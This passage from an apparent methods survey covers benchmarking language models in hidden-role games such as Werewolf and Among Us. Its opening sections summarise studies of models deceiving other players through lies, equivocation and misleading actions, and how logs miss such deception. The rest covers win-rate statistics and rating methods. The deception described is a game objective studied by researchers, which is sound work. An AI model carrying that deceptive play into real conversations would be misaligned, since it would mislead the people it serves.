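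These findings support the claim that Werewolves and villagers speak differently, but they don't show that lying caused the difference, because the two roles also have different goals and knowledge. Simple text classifiers could separate the village's special roles from ordinary villagers with 90% accuracy, even though both are on the same side. Cui and colleagues also describe their results as role-associated language rather than verified lying.

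### Deception that a log can't catch

A player can deceive without making a false claim. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) analyzed 1,100 games of Among Us and found that models deceived mainly through equivocation (vague or evasive language) rather than outright lies. The models equivocated more under social pressure, but this rarely improved their win rates.

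Yuan and colleagues seem to reach a different conclusion, describing the Ducks' deception as crude and easy to disprove. The program classified only 1.3% of the Ducks' deceptive claims as near misses rather than plainly false. However, it can classify a claim as a near miss only if the claim is about duration, such as "I was there the whole time" from a player who was there briefly. The extractor's instructions also exclude vague claims. The score therefore misses most subtle deception, including the kind Milkowski and Weninger found to be common.

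Players can also mislead others through their actions, which a count of false statements doesn't include. QUACK's Ducks can pretend to do tasks, and *Lies We Can See* (2026) presents a 3D version of Among Us for studying verbal and nonverbal deception together.

### Errors caused by limited memory

Some false statements come from the way the harness stores the game's history. When Game Arena drops the oldest part of a long log, a player may have to guess about a vote it can no longer see. In Clocktower Radio, a player condensing its own notes may write down the wrong name and then sincerely repeat the error for the rest of the game.

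Researchers should therefore save the exact prompt that produced each statement. If the correct information was missing from the prompt, the harness contributed to the error. If the information was there, the model ignored it, misread it or lied. Errors in a model's own notes are caused by the model, but they are not evidence of deception.

Mittal keeps the full history, which avoids this kind of loss. But doing so makes prompts longer and more expensive, and a model can still overlook information in them.

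QUACK suggests that better records alone would not prevent most errors. Its players made false claims about where people had been, even though they received a record of their own movements and encounters and games averaged only 14 to 26 time steps, depending on the setting. How the harness presents information may also matter. In 30 games with GPT-5.5, removing the images and keeping only the text raised the hallucination rate from 12.4% to 17.4%.

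To find out how much truncation matters, researchers could replay the same moments with the complete history and ask the model neutral questions about past events. If its answers improve, missing information probably caused some of the original false statements.

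## Deciding how many games are enough

Luck affects a win rate even when the sides are balanced, every reply is usable and no player misremembers a vote. If two equally good models each play 60 games, one finishes at least ten percentage points ahead about three times in ten. A researcher therefore needs to know how large a gap luck alone can produce, and how many games it takes to detect a real difference between models.

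### The random error in a win rate

If a model has a chance *p* of winning each game, its win rate over *n* independent games typically differs from *p* by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. For a 50% chance and 60 games, the standard error is 6.5 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many games.

The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed win rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when there are few games or the rate is close to 0% or 100%. GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 games in Foaster's 2025 Werewolf tournament, and the textbook formula puts its true win rate between 92% and 101%. If it had won all 60, the interval would have had zero width. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out this flaw in tests of AI agents. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this kind of error bar for evaluations with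 fewer than a few hundred data points.

Both recommend the Wilson interval for a single success rate. It contains every true win rate that would put the observed result within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that true rate instead of the observed one. Solving for the two ends gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *p* is now the observed win rate and *z* is 1.96. The middle of the interval is the win rate the model would have after about two extra wins and two extra losses. This keeps the interval between 0% and 100%, and a record of 60 wins in 60 games gives a range of 94% to 100%.

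### What 60 games per model can show

Reports differ on how many games Foaster ran, which affects the intervals the formula gives. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports 210 games in total but also says that every pair of models played ten games per role. Seven models form 21 pairs, so 210 games is ten per pair, while ten per role would be twenty per pair, or 420 games. Foaster's leaderboard lists 60 games for each model, which matches ten games against each of six opponents, five on each side. Using the "per role" figure would make the intervals about 30% too narrow.

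| Model | Wins in 60 games | Win rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58 | 96.7% | 89% to 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38 | 63.3% | 51% to 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 51.7% | 39% to 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 15.0% | 8% to 26% |

GPT-5 is clearly ahead of the others, and GPT-OSS-120B is clearly behind GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The order of the two Gemini models is much less certain. Pro finished second, 11.7 points ahead of Flash in third, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about 6 points behind to 29 points ahead.

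Calculating an interval for the difference between two models' win rates is better than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. Suppose one model wins 40 of 60 games and another wins 28 of 60. Their Wilson intervals, 54% to 77% and 35% to 59%, overlap, but the difference is 20 points with a margin of about 17, so the interval for the difference excludes zero. Non-overlapping intervals are good evidence of a difference, but models whose intervals overlap may still differ.

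Results for a single role are less precise because each model played only 30 games as the Werewolves. Foaster measured how often the village voted out one of its own members in those games. The Decoder reports that this rate fell from 60% on the first day to 44% on the second for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Foaster attributes to the information that builds up during a game. With at most 30 votes on each day, the margin of error on that 16-point fall is roughly 25 points. The evidence for a general decline is stronger, since the rate fell for all six models other than GPT-5. If rises and falls were equally likely, all six would fall one time in 64.

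Results for individual pairings are even less certain. If a village beats a particular model's Werewolves in all five games, the Wilson interval for its win rate is 57% to 100%, and if it wins four of the five, the interval is 38% to 96%.

### How many games a comparison needs

A researcher can use the same reasoning before playing any games. The usual aim is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference if it exists, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if it doesn't. For two models with true win rates *p₁* and *p₂*, a standard formula for the number of games each must play is

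n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Detecting a difference between win rates of 60% and 50% takes about 385 games per model, with a 5% two-sided false-alarm rate and 80% power. The formula is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, where 7.85 is set by the chosen false-alarm rate and power, 0.49 is the sum of the two win-rate variances (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5), and 0.01 is the squared difference between the win rates. A slightly stricter version gives 388 games.

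| True win rates | Games needed per model |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | About 90 |
| 60% and 50% | About 390 |
| 55% and 50% | About 1,560 |
| 52% and 50% | About 9,800 |

About 20 games per model would have been enough to detect a gap as large as the one between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Detecting a gap as large as the one between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash takes about 280 games per model.

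Detecting a 10-point difference in win rates as Werewolves takes about 390 Werewolf games per model, or 780 games if each model plays each side half the time. For seven models in team-against-team play, that comes to 2,730 games, 13 times as many as Foaster ran.

The cost of running games depends heavily on the models. He and colleagues spent about $170 on API fees for the 4,588 games in SocialGym's tournament, but seven of their ten models ran on local hardware, and many of the games were much simpler than Werewolf.

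Playing too few games also exaggerates the differences between models when a benchmark reports only the statistically significant ones. With 60 games per model, the observed gap has to be about 18 points to be significant. If the true gap is 10 points, the experiment will detect it only about 20% of the time, and the reported gap will then be at least 80% too large.

### Why one ranking needs thousands of games and another needs hundreds

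Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tested how the number of games affects Game Arena's Werewolf ranking. For each pair of models, they counted the games that one won and the other lost, and treated the model with more of these wins as better. They then looked for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, since no ranking can agree with all three results.

The full set of 31,472 games contained no cycles. Random samples of 1,000 games contained 2.05 cycles on average, while samples of 31,472 games drawn with replacement averaged 0.05. The cycles in the small samples were therefore probably noise, not evidence that some models have a special advantage over particular opponents.

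A sample of 1,000 games is still useful. If all eight models were equally good, every pairwise result would be a coin flip, and there would be about 14 three-model cycles on average. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues don't state whether they also counted longer cycles, but their figure of 2.05 is well below 14 either way.

The lack of cycles in the full data also doesn't prove that the order is right. If luck swaps two neighboring models, the ranking changes but still has no cycle. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 came second and third with Elo ratings of 124 and 122, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely (116 to 132 and 115 to 130). A 2-point lead predicts a win rate of 50.3%. Confirming a lead that small would take more than 200,000 games between the two models.

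SocialGym's results suggest that a fairly small sample of games may be enough to rank models overall. A random fifth of its games, about 800, reproduced the overall ranking of ten models with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. That ranking also includes games without hidden roles.

A correlation of 0.94 can leave every model in the wrong place. With ten models, swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on gives that value. The figure is also somewhat inflated because the 800 games are part of the full set. When He and colleagues compared the earlier half of the deals with the later half, which have no games in common, the correlation was 0.88. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o came first and second in both halves, so the top of the ranking was more stable than this figure suggests.

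SocialGym needs fewer games mainly because its models differ more in skill. They range from Qwen3-1.7B, small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5-mini. In the hidden-role games, 281 Elo points separate the best model from the worst, compared with 151 in Game Arena, which tested only leading companies' models. The two Elo scales come from different harnesses, so the comparison is rough.

Even SocialGym's full tournament didn't separate the closest pairs of models. It separated 38 of the 45 pairs at 95% confidence, and the 1,620 hidden-role games alone separated 35. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma3-27B both had an overall rating of 1019. A few hundred games can show that GPT-5-mini plays better than Qwen3-1.7B, but they can't show whether GPT-4o-mini or Gemma3-27B ranks third.

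He and colleagues also resampled the results of each game separately. In 17 of the 18 games, the typical resampled ranking correlated at 0.90 or higher with the full ranking, despite only 54 games per model. However, the resampling treats several pairwise results from the same game as independent, so it probably overstates how stable the rankings are.

### Getting more from each game

One way to save games is to give both models the same deals. Suppose two models each play the village in the same 100 deals, against the same Werewolves:

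- Both win 45 deals.
- Both lose 36.
- Only the first model wins 15.
- Only the second model wins 4.

The first model wins 60% of the deals and the second wins 49%. If the two models had played unrelated deals, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 12% of the time between equally good models. But they played the same deals, and the 81 with the same result for both models provide no evidence about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 19, which split 15 to 4 in favor of the first model. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses this version of the test, known as the exact version, because the number of differing cases can be small.

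As with mirrored games, pairing helps only if the deal strongly influences who wins. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same players can play the same deal differently each time. In SocialGym's version of Survivor, six players vote one another out and a jury picks the winner. When He and colleagues ran the same deals twice with the same models in the same seats, the winner changed 73% of the time. If all six players were equally likely to win, the winner would change 83% of the time. A deal may matter more in Werewolf because, unlike Survivor, it has hidden roles, and the deal determines who the Seer is. A researcher can test how much the deal matters by replaying a few dozen deals with nothing changed and checking how often the same side wins.

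The two games of a mirrored match are also paired, and the analysis must account for that pairing or it loses the precision the design was meant to provide.

Counting smaller events, such as votes, adds less data than it seems to, because events in the same game are not independent. GPT-5-mini cast 151 village votes in 27 games of SocialGym's Werewolf. If one speech wins over a whole village, the villagers' votes are closer to one observation than to several. With a correlation of 0.5 between votes in the same game, those 151 votes would be worth about 46 independent ones, and the correct confidence interval would be 1.8 times as wide as the one the usual formula gives.

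The effect can be much larger. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), repeated trials shared a prompt, a history and a game. Resampling whole groups of trials instead of individual ones widened the intervals for single models by a median factor of 4.1. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues similarly resample whole 100-hand episodes in poker. The equivalent for votes or statements in Werewolf is to resample whole games.

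Another option is to schedule more games for the pairs that most need them. Game Arena schedules a fixed number for each pair, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues plan to shift games from lopsided matches to close ones. This would help to a limited extent with pairs like Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2.

If the decision to play more games depends on earlier results, the analysis has to account for that. If a researcher compares two equally skilled models after each of five equal batches of games, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, the false-alarm rate is about 14%. Researchers should fix either the number of games or the stopping rule in advance.

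### Testing many pairs, roles and games at once

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison, but readers of a leaderboard make many. Foaster's seven models form 21 pairs, so about one pair would differ significantly by chance even if all seven models were equally good. SocialGym's ten models form 45 pairs, and comparing each pair on both sides of six hidden-role games makes 540 comparisons, which would produce about 27 false alarms if those models were equally good.

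Small samples can easily produce striking results by chance. In Foaster's tournament, each of seven models played as the village against each of the other six as Werewolves, for 42 pairings of five games each. If every pairing were evenly matched, one side would still win all five games in two or three pairings on average. If ten equally good models each played 27 games as Werewolves in a balanced game, the luckiest would win about 65% of its games on average. A reader who saw only that model's result might conclude that it was an unusually good liar.

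The Holm correction is a simple way to control these errors. For each comparison, the researcher calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equal. The smallest p-value counts as significant if it is below 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest if it is below 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, applies this correction across all 378 pairs of its models.

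For Foaster's 21 pairs, the strictest threshold is 0.24%. GPT-5's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro easily passes, with a p-value below 0.01%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash has a p-value of about 20% and would fail even without the correction. Planning for the stricter threshold nearly doubles the number of games needed to tell 60% from 50%, from about 390 per model to about 740. Choosing one or two main comparisons in advance and labeling the rest as exploratory requires fewer games.

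An apparently strong result may not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A playbook raised GPT-5-mini's Werewolf win rate in self-play from 37% to 67%, an increase that has a p-value of about 0.1% when tested alone. But He and colleagues report win rates for nine kinds of added text on both sides of three games, or 54 comparisons with ordinary play. The strictest Holm threshold is then 0.09%, which the result narrowly misses, although an analysis that used the matching deals might be more favorable.

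The model later revised the playbook three times, and its Werewolves won 47%, 55% and 50% of their games. The revisions may have made the advice worse. But the 67% may also have been partly luck, since it was the largest gain of the 54, and in that case we would expect a drop. The playbook probably helps, but by less than 30 points.

Running many tests can also make models look worse than they are. He and colleagues tested whether each of ten models could find hidden opponents better than chance in each of the six hidden-role games, and nine of the ten failed to show a reliable advantage in at least one. If a model is better than chance in all six games, and each test independently has an 80% chance of detecting this, the model will pass all six tests only 26% of the time. Failing one test out of six is therefore weak evidence of a weakness, and He and colleagues caution that it doesn't show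 that a model plays at chance. Qwen3-1.7B's failure in five of the six games is much harder to attribute to low statistical power.

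## Turning game results into ratings

Most leaderboards publish ratings instead of win rates, because a rating can account for the strength of a model's opponents. But hidden-role games produce team results, so every rating method needs a rule for turning them into a rating for each model. The methods differ in how much weight they give to each side, each opponent and each game. Some also make the ratings look much more precise than they are.

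### Elo and the order of games

Elo, a system developed for chess, updates the ratings after every game. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, A's predicted chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A's new rating is then

R_A + K × (S − E),

where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. K sets the size of the steps and is usually between 10 and 40. With K = 32, a model that beats an equally rated opponent gains 16 points.

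The final ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and each wins five of ten games. A finishes about 50 points behind B if it wins the first five and loses the rest, and about 50 points ahead if the order is reversed. As A's rating rises, each further win adds less and each loss subtracts more, so the latest results have the most influence.

This makes sense for chess players, whose ability changes over time. A fixed version of a language model has the same ability in every game, so the order of its results only adds noise.

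### Bradley-Terry ratings

The Bradley-Terry model makes the same kind of prediction as Elo but fits all the results at once, so their order doesn't matter. Each model i has a strength θᵢ, and its chance of beating model j is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(θⱼ − θᵢ)).

If wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j, the fit chooses the strengths that maximize

Σ wᵢⱼ × ln P(i beats j).

Multiplying the strengths by 400/ln 10, or about 174, puts them on the Elo scale. In the ten-game example, A and B get the same rating whichever of them won first.

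Clocktower Radio switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry on April 4, 2026, and describes the new ratings as similar but more stable. SocialGym, by He and colleagues, also uses Bradley-Terry, partly because each pair of models played only six games of each kind, too few for Elo's step-by-step updates to settle.

Only the differences between Bradley-Terry ratings mean anything, so each benchmark sets its own reference point. Game Arena gives its lowest-rated model 0, and SocialGym sets the average at 1000, so a rating of 151 on Game Arena can't be compared with 1139 on SocialGym. GPT-5 mini's published interval on Game Arena runs from 0 to 0 because it is the lowest-rated model and its rating is fixed at 0. Its strength is as uncertain as any other model's, but that uncertainty appears in the other models' intervals.

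When every pair of models plays equally often, Bradley-Terry ranks the models in the same order as their win rates, as Tang, Wang and Jin prove for uniform matchmaking in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025). In a balanced tournament, the ratings can therefore be used to predict results, but they don't change the ranking.

#### Shrinkage toward the average

A model that wins every game has no finite Bradley-Terry rating, because a higher rating always fits its results better. SocialGym avoids this with a penalty that pulls every rating toward 1000.

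Adding one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent to a model's record illustrates the effect. If the model has won 8 of 10 games, its lead over that opponent falls from 241 Elo points to 191, but if it has won 800 of 1,000, the lead falls by less than 1 point. Two models with the same win rate can therefore have quite different ratings if one has played many more games.

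He et al. note that SocialGym's ratings for single games stay closer to 1000 than its overall ratings do, because single-game ratings use fewer results. A narrow spread of ratings in one game is therefore not good evidence that the game separates models poorly. The 1000 is the average rating of the ten models in the tournament, so a very strong new model with few games would be rated too close to that average.

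### TrueSkill and OpenSkill

Microsoft developed TrueSkill to rate players in online games, including team games. It gives each player an estimated skill μ and an uncertainty σ. A team's skill is the sum of its members' skills, and team A's predicted chance of beating team B is

Φ((Σμ_A − Σμ_B) / c), where c² = Σ(σᵢ² + β²) over all players in the game.

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β describes how much a player's performance varies from game to game. After the game, each winner's μ rises by

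(σᵢ²/c) × v(t), where v(t) = φ(t)/Φ(t).

In this formula, t is the winning team's total skill minus the losing team's, divided by c, and φ is the normal density. Each loser's μ falls by the corresponding amount. The update also shrinks every player's σ², multiplying it by 1 − (σᵢ²/c²) × v(t) × (v(t) + t). Tang and colleagues print c² instead of c in the update for μ, which appears to be a typo.

With the usual starting values (μ = 25, σ = 25/3 and β = 25/6), a new player who beats another new player gains 4.2 points. Once both players' σ has fallen to 1, the same win adds only 0.13 points. TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill*, which explains the ratings on a platform of text games for language models, notes that early games have a larger effect. This doesn't necessarily give them more weight in the final rating. A student's second exam moves their average more than the tenth does, although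 both count equally in the final average.

Unequal teams are a bigger problem in Werewolf. If eight new models play as two Werewolves and six villagers, each with a starting skill of 25, TrueSkill adds up the skills on each team (50 against 150) and gives the village a 99.99% chance of winning. A village win would change each rating by less than 0.001 points, while a Werewolf win would change it by about 11.

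OpenSkill, an open-source relative of TrueSkill, also adds up teammates' skills by default. A benchmark that uses either method for Werewolf should average the skills within each team or include a separate term for the side. TextArena describes separate ratings for each game but doesn't mention separate ratings for each role.

### One strength for two different jobs

Standard Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings assume that a model has one strength, whichever side it plays. If Werewolves usually win under the rules, the simplest correction is to add a constant h for their advantage:

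P(i's Werewolves beat j's village) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h + θᵢ − θⱼ)).

This corrects for an uneven number of games on each side, but it still assumes that a good Werewolf is an equally good villager. A role-conditioned rating drops that assumption by replacing h + θᵢ with a Werewolf strength wᵢ and θⱼ with a village strength vⱼ.

Suppose the rules favor neither side. Model A is 100 Elo points better than average as the Werewolves and 100 points worse as the village, and model B is the reverse. When A and B play each other, they are evenly matched because both are in their stronger role or both are in their weaker one. Against an average model C, A wins 64% of its games as the Werewolves and 36% as the village, and B's percentages are reversed. All three models win half of their games and get the same single rating.

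The difference between A and B shows up only in the games against C. Two models that play only each other can't get meaningful role-conditioned ratings, because no chain of games connects A's Werewolf rating to its village rating. Connecting them requires at least three models or some self-play.

### Results that don't fit the formula

Tang and colleagues tested whether real results follow the Bradley-Terry model in eight datasets, including chess, Go, tennis and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two language models' answers. For most of the datasets, they fitted ratings to half of the games, then fitted the model again to the other half and checked whether adding the two players' individual ratings from the first half improved predictions. If the model were correct, these ratings would not help, because only the difference between them would matter and the new fit would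 already capture it. They rejected the model for all eight datasets.

However, a rating model can predict well even when its assumptions are wrong. Elo or one of its close relatives gave the best predictions in seven of the eight datasets, beating methods that allow for cycles among the players. The more flexible methods have more numbers to estimate, so they do badly with limited data. In these experiments, they typically fell behind when there were fewer than about 1,000 games for every player in the pool. SocialGym has 162 hidden-role games per model by that measure, so a more complicated rating would probably be less accurate there. But this evidence is only indirect, because none of the eight datasets involved hidden roles or teams.

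The wrong formula can produce larger errors when the schedule is uneven. Tang and colleagues give an example with five players, numbered from best to worst, and only four pairings: 1 against 2, 2 against 4, 4 against 5, and 3 against 5. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games, but they never meet. Player 3 beats player 5 in 99% of games, and player 5 does almost as well as player 4 when those two meet. Bradley-Terry therefore rates player 3 about 640 Elo points above player 2, which implies that player 3 would win 98% of games between them.

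Playing more games doesn't fix this error. In a simulation of 10,000 games, the confidence intervals for players 2 and 3 were far apart, so their order looked certain even though it was wrong. These intervals account for luck in the results but not for a mistake in the formula. A new model that has played only one or two opponents on a leaderboard could have the same problem.

### How the pool of opponents changes a rating

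Even with a balanced schedule, Bradley-Terry can rank models in an order that some readers wouldn't want. Suppose models X, Y and Z each play 100 games against each of the others. X beats both Y and Z by 55 games to 45, and Y beats Z by 90 to 10. Y wins 67.5% of its games and X wins 55%, so Bradley-Terry ranks Y first even though X beats both opponents. If Z were removed, X would rank first.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, describe this failure in Elo and propose a rating that avoids it. A Bradley-Terry fit adds a penalty for each result that contradicts the ratings, and this penalty grows without limit as the result becomes more surprising. Their method caps the penalty for each result at 1. They prove that, under this method, a player who beats every other player head to head comes first.

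Which ranking is better depends on what it will be used for. Y is the better choice for winning as many games as possible against this pool, while X is better if the opponent will be the strongest of the three.

Adding near-copies of Z would increase Y's lead further. Liu, Gemp and colleagues studied this kind of redundancy in leaderboards where models answer users' prompts, in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). They simulated a leaderboard to which developers keep adding whichever model gets the highest Elo rating. Over 32 trials, the models increasingly specialized in skills that happened to be common among the starting prompts, at the expense of other skills.

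In a hidden-role benchmark, the opponents serve as the prompts. If several small models from one family all believe the first player who claims to be the Seer, a model that always makes this claim as a Werewolf will get a high rating. That rating could fall sharply if the benchmark kept only one model from the family.

### Eight results from one game

When one model plays two werewolves and another plays four villagers, each game produces one result, but a method that compares every werewolf with every villager counts it as 2 × 4 = 8 identical pairwise results. Treating these as independent makes 100 games look like 800 and narrows the confidence interval by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

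SocialGym has this problem. It counts every pair of players on opposite teams as one result, then computes its intervals by resampling those results instead of whole games.

| Game | Team sizes | Identical results per game | Interval too narrow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 2 and 4 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Undercover | 2 and 4 | 8 | 2.8 |
| Resistance | 2 and 3 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Chameleon | 1 and 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
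| Insider | 1 and 4 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Spyfall | 1 and 3 | 3 | 1.7 |

Counting pairs this way across all 18 competitive games gives 3,702 results per model, which matches the number SocialGym lists for GPT-5-mini.

For the rating that combines all six hidden-role games, the average of these factors isn't quite right, because the games with the most copies also contribute the most results. The variance is too small by a factor of about

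(8² + 8² + 6² + 4² + 4² + 3²) / (8 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 4 + 3) = 205/33 = 6.2,

so the intervals should be about 2.5 times as wide. GPT-5-mini's hidden-role rating of 1139 has a published interval of 1122 to 1154. The corrected interval would be roughly 1100 to 1180. By the benchmark's own test, which asks whether two intervals overlap, the hidden-role games would separate about 30 of the 45 pairs of models, not 35.

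Counting pairs also affects the ratings. Werewolf and Undercover supply almost half of the results in the hidden-role rating, while Spyfall supplies 9%, although each model played each game 54 times. The extra pairs also weaken the pull toward 1000, because the fit counts each Werewolf game as eight pieces of evidence.

In team-against-team play, the analyst can solve this by entering one result per game. At a mixed table, all the pairs are useful because they involve different models, but the analyst should resample whole games. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues resample this way in Game Arena, so they don't treat the 12 Werewolf-villager pairs in each game as independent when computing intervals.

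### Game Arena's equilibrium rating

Game Arena's main Werewolf rating comes from an imaginary game about choosing models and roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues first calculate v(a, r), the share of games that model a won in role r. The imaginary game then has three players:

- Player A picks a model, a.
- Player B picks a model, b.
- The role-picker picks a role, r.

Player A receives v(a, r) − v(b, r), player B receives the negative of that, and the role-picker receives the absolute difference. For example, if the role is Seer and models a and b win 50% and 44% of their games in that role, A gets 6 points, B loses 6 and the role-picker gets 6. The role-picker therefore scores more by choosing roles in which the two models' win rates differ more.

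The solution is a correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of a role and two models from a probability distribution and privately tells each player what to pick. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player can do better on average by picking something else. A model's rating is its average payoff against the opposing models and roles in this distribution:

rating(a) = Σ x(b, r) × [v(a, r) − v(b, r)],

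where x(b, r) is the probability of drawing opponent b and role r.

#### Choosing among equilibria

A game can have many equilibria that give different ratings. Suppose model P wins 6 percentage points more often than Q as a Werewolf, but Q wins 2 points more often as a villager. If both players always pick P, the role-picker gets nothing from any role, so it has no reason to prefer one. This is an equilibrium as long as the role is Werewolf at least a quarter of the time. Q's rating is 0 if the role is Werewolf a quarter of the time, and −6 points if it is always Werewolf.

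Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues choose the equilibrium that spreads probability most evenly across combinations of picks. This is the one with the highest entropy, −Σ x ln x, where x is the probability of each combination. They chose it to avoid a solution that relies on a single role, which would make the ratings sensitive to noise in that role's results.

But if one model has the highest win rate in every role, both players always pick it. The role-picker then gains nothing by choosing one role over another, so maximum entropy gives all four roles equal weight. Each model's rating is the average gap between its win rate and the best model's, and the role-picker has no effect on the result.

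Liu and colleagues, who designed the original version with prompts in place of roles, anticipated this problem. In their game, one of the two model-pickers loses one point for picking the same model as the other. Game Arena's published payoffs have no such penalty. Its results also look close to the case with one dominant model, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a rating of 0.10% and every other model has a negative rating. In an exact equilibrium, no model could have a rating above zero, because a picker would gain by switching to that model, so the 0.10% probably reflects an approximate solution.

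Redundancy can still affect the rating in two ways. First, the win rates v(a, r) are averages over the whole pool, so near-copies of a weak opponent change them before the imaginary game begins. Second, maximum entropy is itself sensitive to copies. Liu and colleagues point out that spreading probability evenly over two strategies gives each one half, but adding nine copies of the second gives that strategy and its copies a combined 10/11. They propose a different entropy measure that treats copies as one strategy, but Game Arena's description mentions only ordinary maximum entropy.

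#### What the percentages mean

GPT-5 mini has the lowest rating, −6.78%. Based on the payoff formula alone, this would suggest that it wins 6.78 percentage points less often than the equilibrium's choice of models in the same roles, but the calculation includes another step that makes this reading doubtful.

Before solving the game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues convert each comparison into a probability. They treat each model's win rate as a normal distribution and calculate how often a draw for one model would exceed a draw for the other. The aim is to give less weight to roles with uncertain results. For the width of each distribution, they use

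σ = √(v(1 − v)).

This is the standard deviation of a single game. Dividing it by the square root of the number of games would give the standard error, but the published description doesn't include that step.

Suppose two models win 55% and 50% of their games as the Seer, and each played about 3,900 games in that role, assuming seats were spread evenly. Dividing the variance of a single game's result by the number of games gives a probability of almost 1 that the first model is better. Without that division, the calculated probability is only 53%, even after a million games.

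If the program follows the description, this step can't adjust for the number of games. The value of σ is close to 0.5 for any win rate between 40% and 60%, so the step treats a role with 100 games about the same as one with 10,000. The conversion also changes the size of the differences between models, although it should barely affect their order. The confidence intervals do reflect the number of games, because they come from resampling games and repeating the whole calculation.

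The Elo ratings are another reason not to read the percentages as win-rate points. If replacing GPT-5 mini with Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised either side's chance of winning by 7 points, Gemini would win about 57% of its games against GPT-5 mini, but its 151-point Elo lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 70%. It is therefore safer to treat the seven-point spread between the best and worst models as a difference on Game Arena's own scale, and the spread may understate how much changing the model in one seat affects a side's chance of winning.

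### Four methods, one order

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also ranked the eight models with three methods based on head-to-head wins, the same counts they had checked for cycles.

- Elo fits a Bradley-Terry model to these wins.
- Copeland's method gives a model one point for each opponent it beats more often than it loses to, and half a point for each tie.
- Ranked Pairs accepts the head-to-head results in order of their margins, skipping any that would create a cycle.

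All three gave the same order as the equilibrium rating. They differ slightly in how many pairs of models have 95% intervals that don't overlap:

| Method | Pairs separated, out of 28 | Neighbors in the ranking separated, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Elo | 23 | 3 |
| Copeland | 24 | 4 |
| Ranked Pairs | 24 | 4 |
| Equilibrium rating | 22 | 3 |

The agreement is reassuring but isn't four independent confirmations. All four methods use the same 31,472 games. Copeland and Ranked Pairs had to agree because the full data contain no cycles, which small samples often do. The more informative result is that Elo and the equilibrium rating agree, since they combine the roles differently:

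| Method | Werewolf | Seer | Doctor | Villager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall win rate | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Head-to-head results | 50% | 8% | 8% | 33% |
| Equilibrium rating, if one model is best in every role | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

These are the approximate weights when a model is equally likely to get any of the eight seats. Werewolf has half the weight in head-to-head results because exactly one of the two opponents must be a Werewolf. A model that is an excellent Seer but a poor Werewolf could rank much higher under the equilibrium rating than under Elo. Game Arena's eight models apparently don't differ enough in this way to change their order.

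Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report that the equilibrium rating has narrower intervals and separates models better than OpenSkill and a version of Elo for groups, especially at the top. The table gives little reason to prefer it over ordinary head-to-head Elo. Unlike Elo, the equilibrium rating separates Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Elo separates GPT-5 mini from both Grok models and the equilibrium rating doesn't. The intervals at the top are also narrow partly because the method keeps a leading model's rating from going far above zero, so resampling the games can't raise it much.

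### Scoring behavior instead of wins

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tried several scores in Game Arena that rate models on what they did during a game, and concluded that these were poor substitutes for wins. The appeal of such scores is that a win or a loss gives very little information about a long game.

The survival rate of important roles was around 50% for most models, so this metric does little to distinguish them. It can also penalize good play, because a Seer may win the game for the village by revealing its findings and then die the next night. A Werewolf may sacrifice itself to make its partner look innocent.

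Scores for identifying opponents and voting successfully hardly varied either. Every model scored around 0.65 on the first and close to 1 on the second. The researchers explain that capable models usually agree on a target during the discussion and then vote together. A vote therefore reflects the group's decision more than the player's own reasoning. A player may also vote against its own judgment to avoid revealing what it knows.

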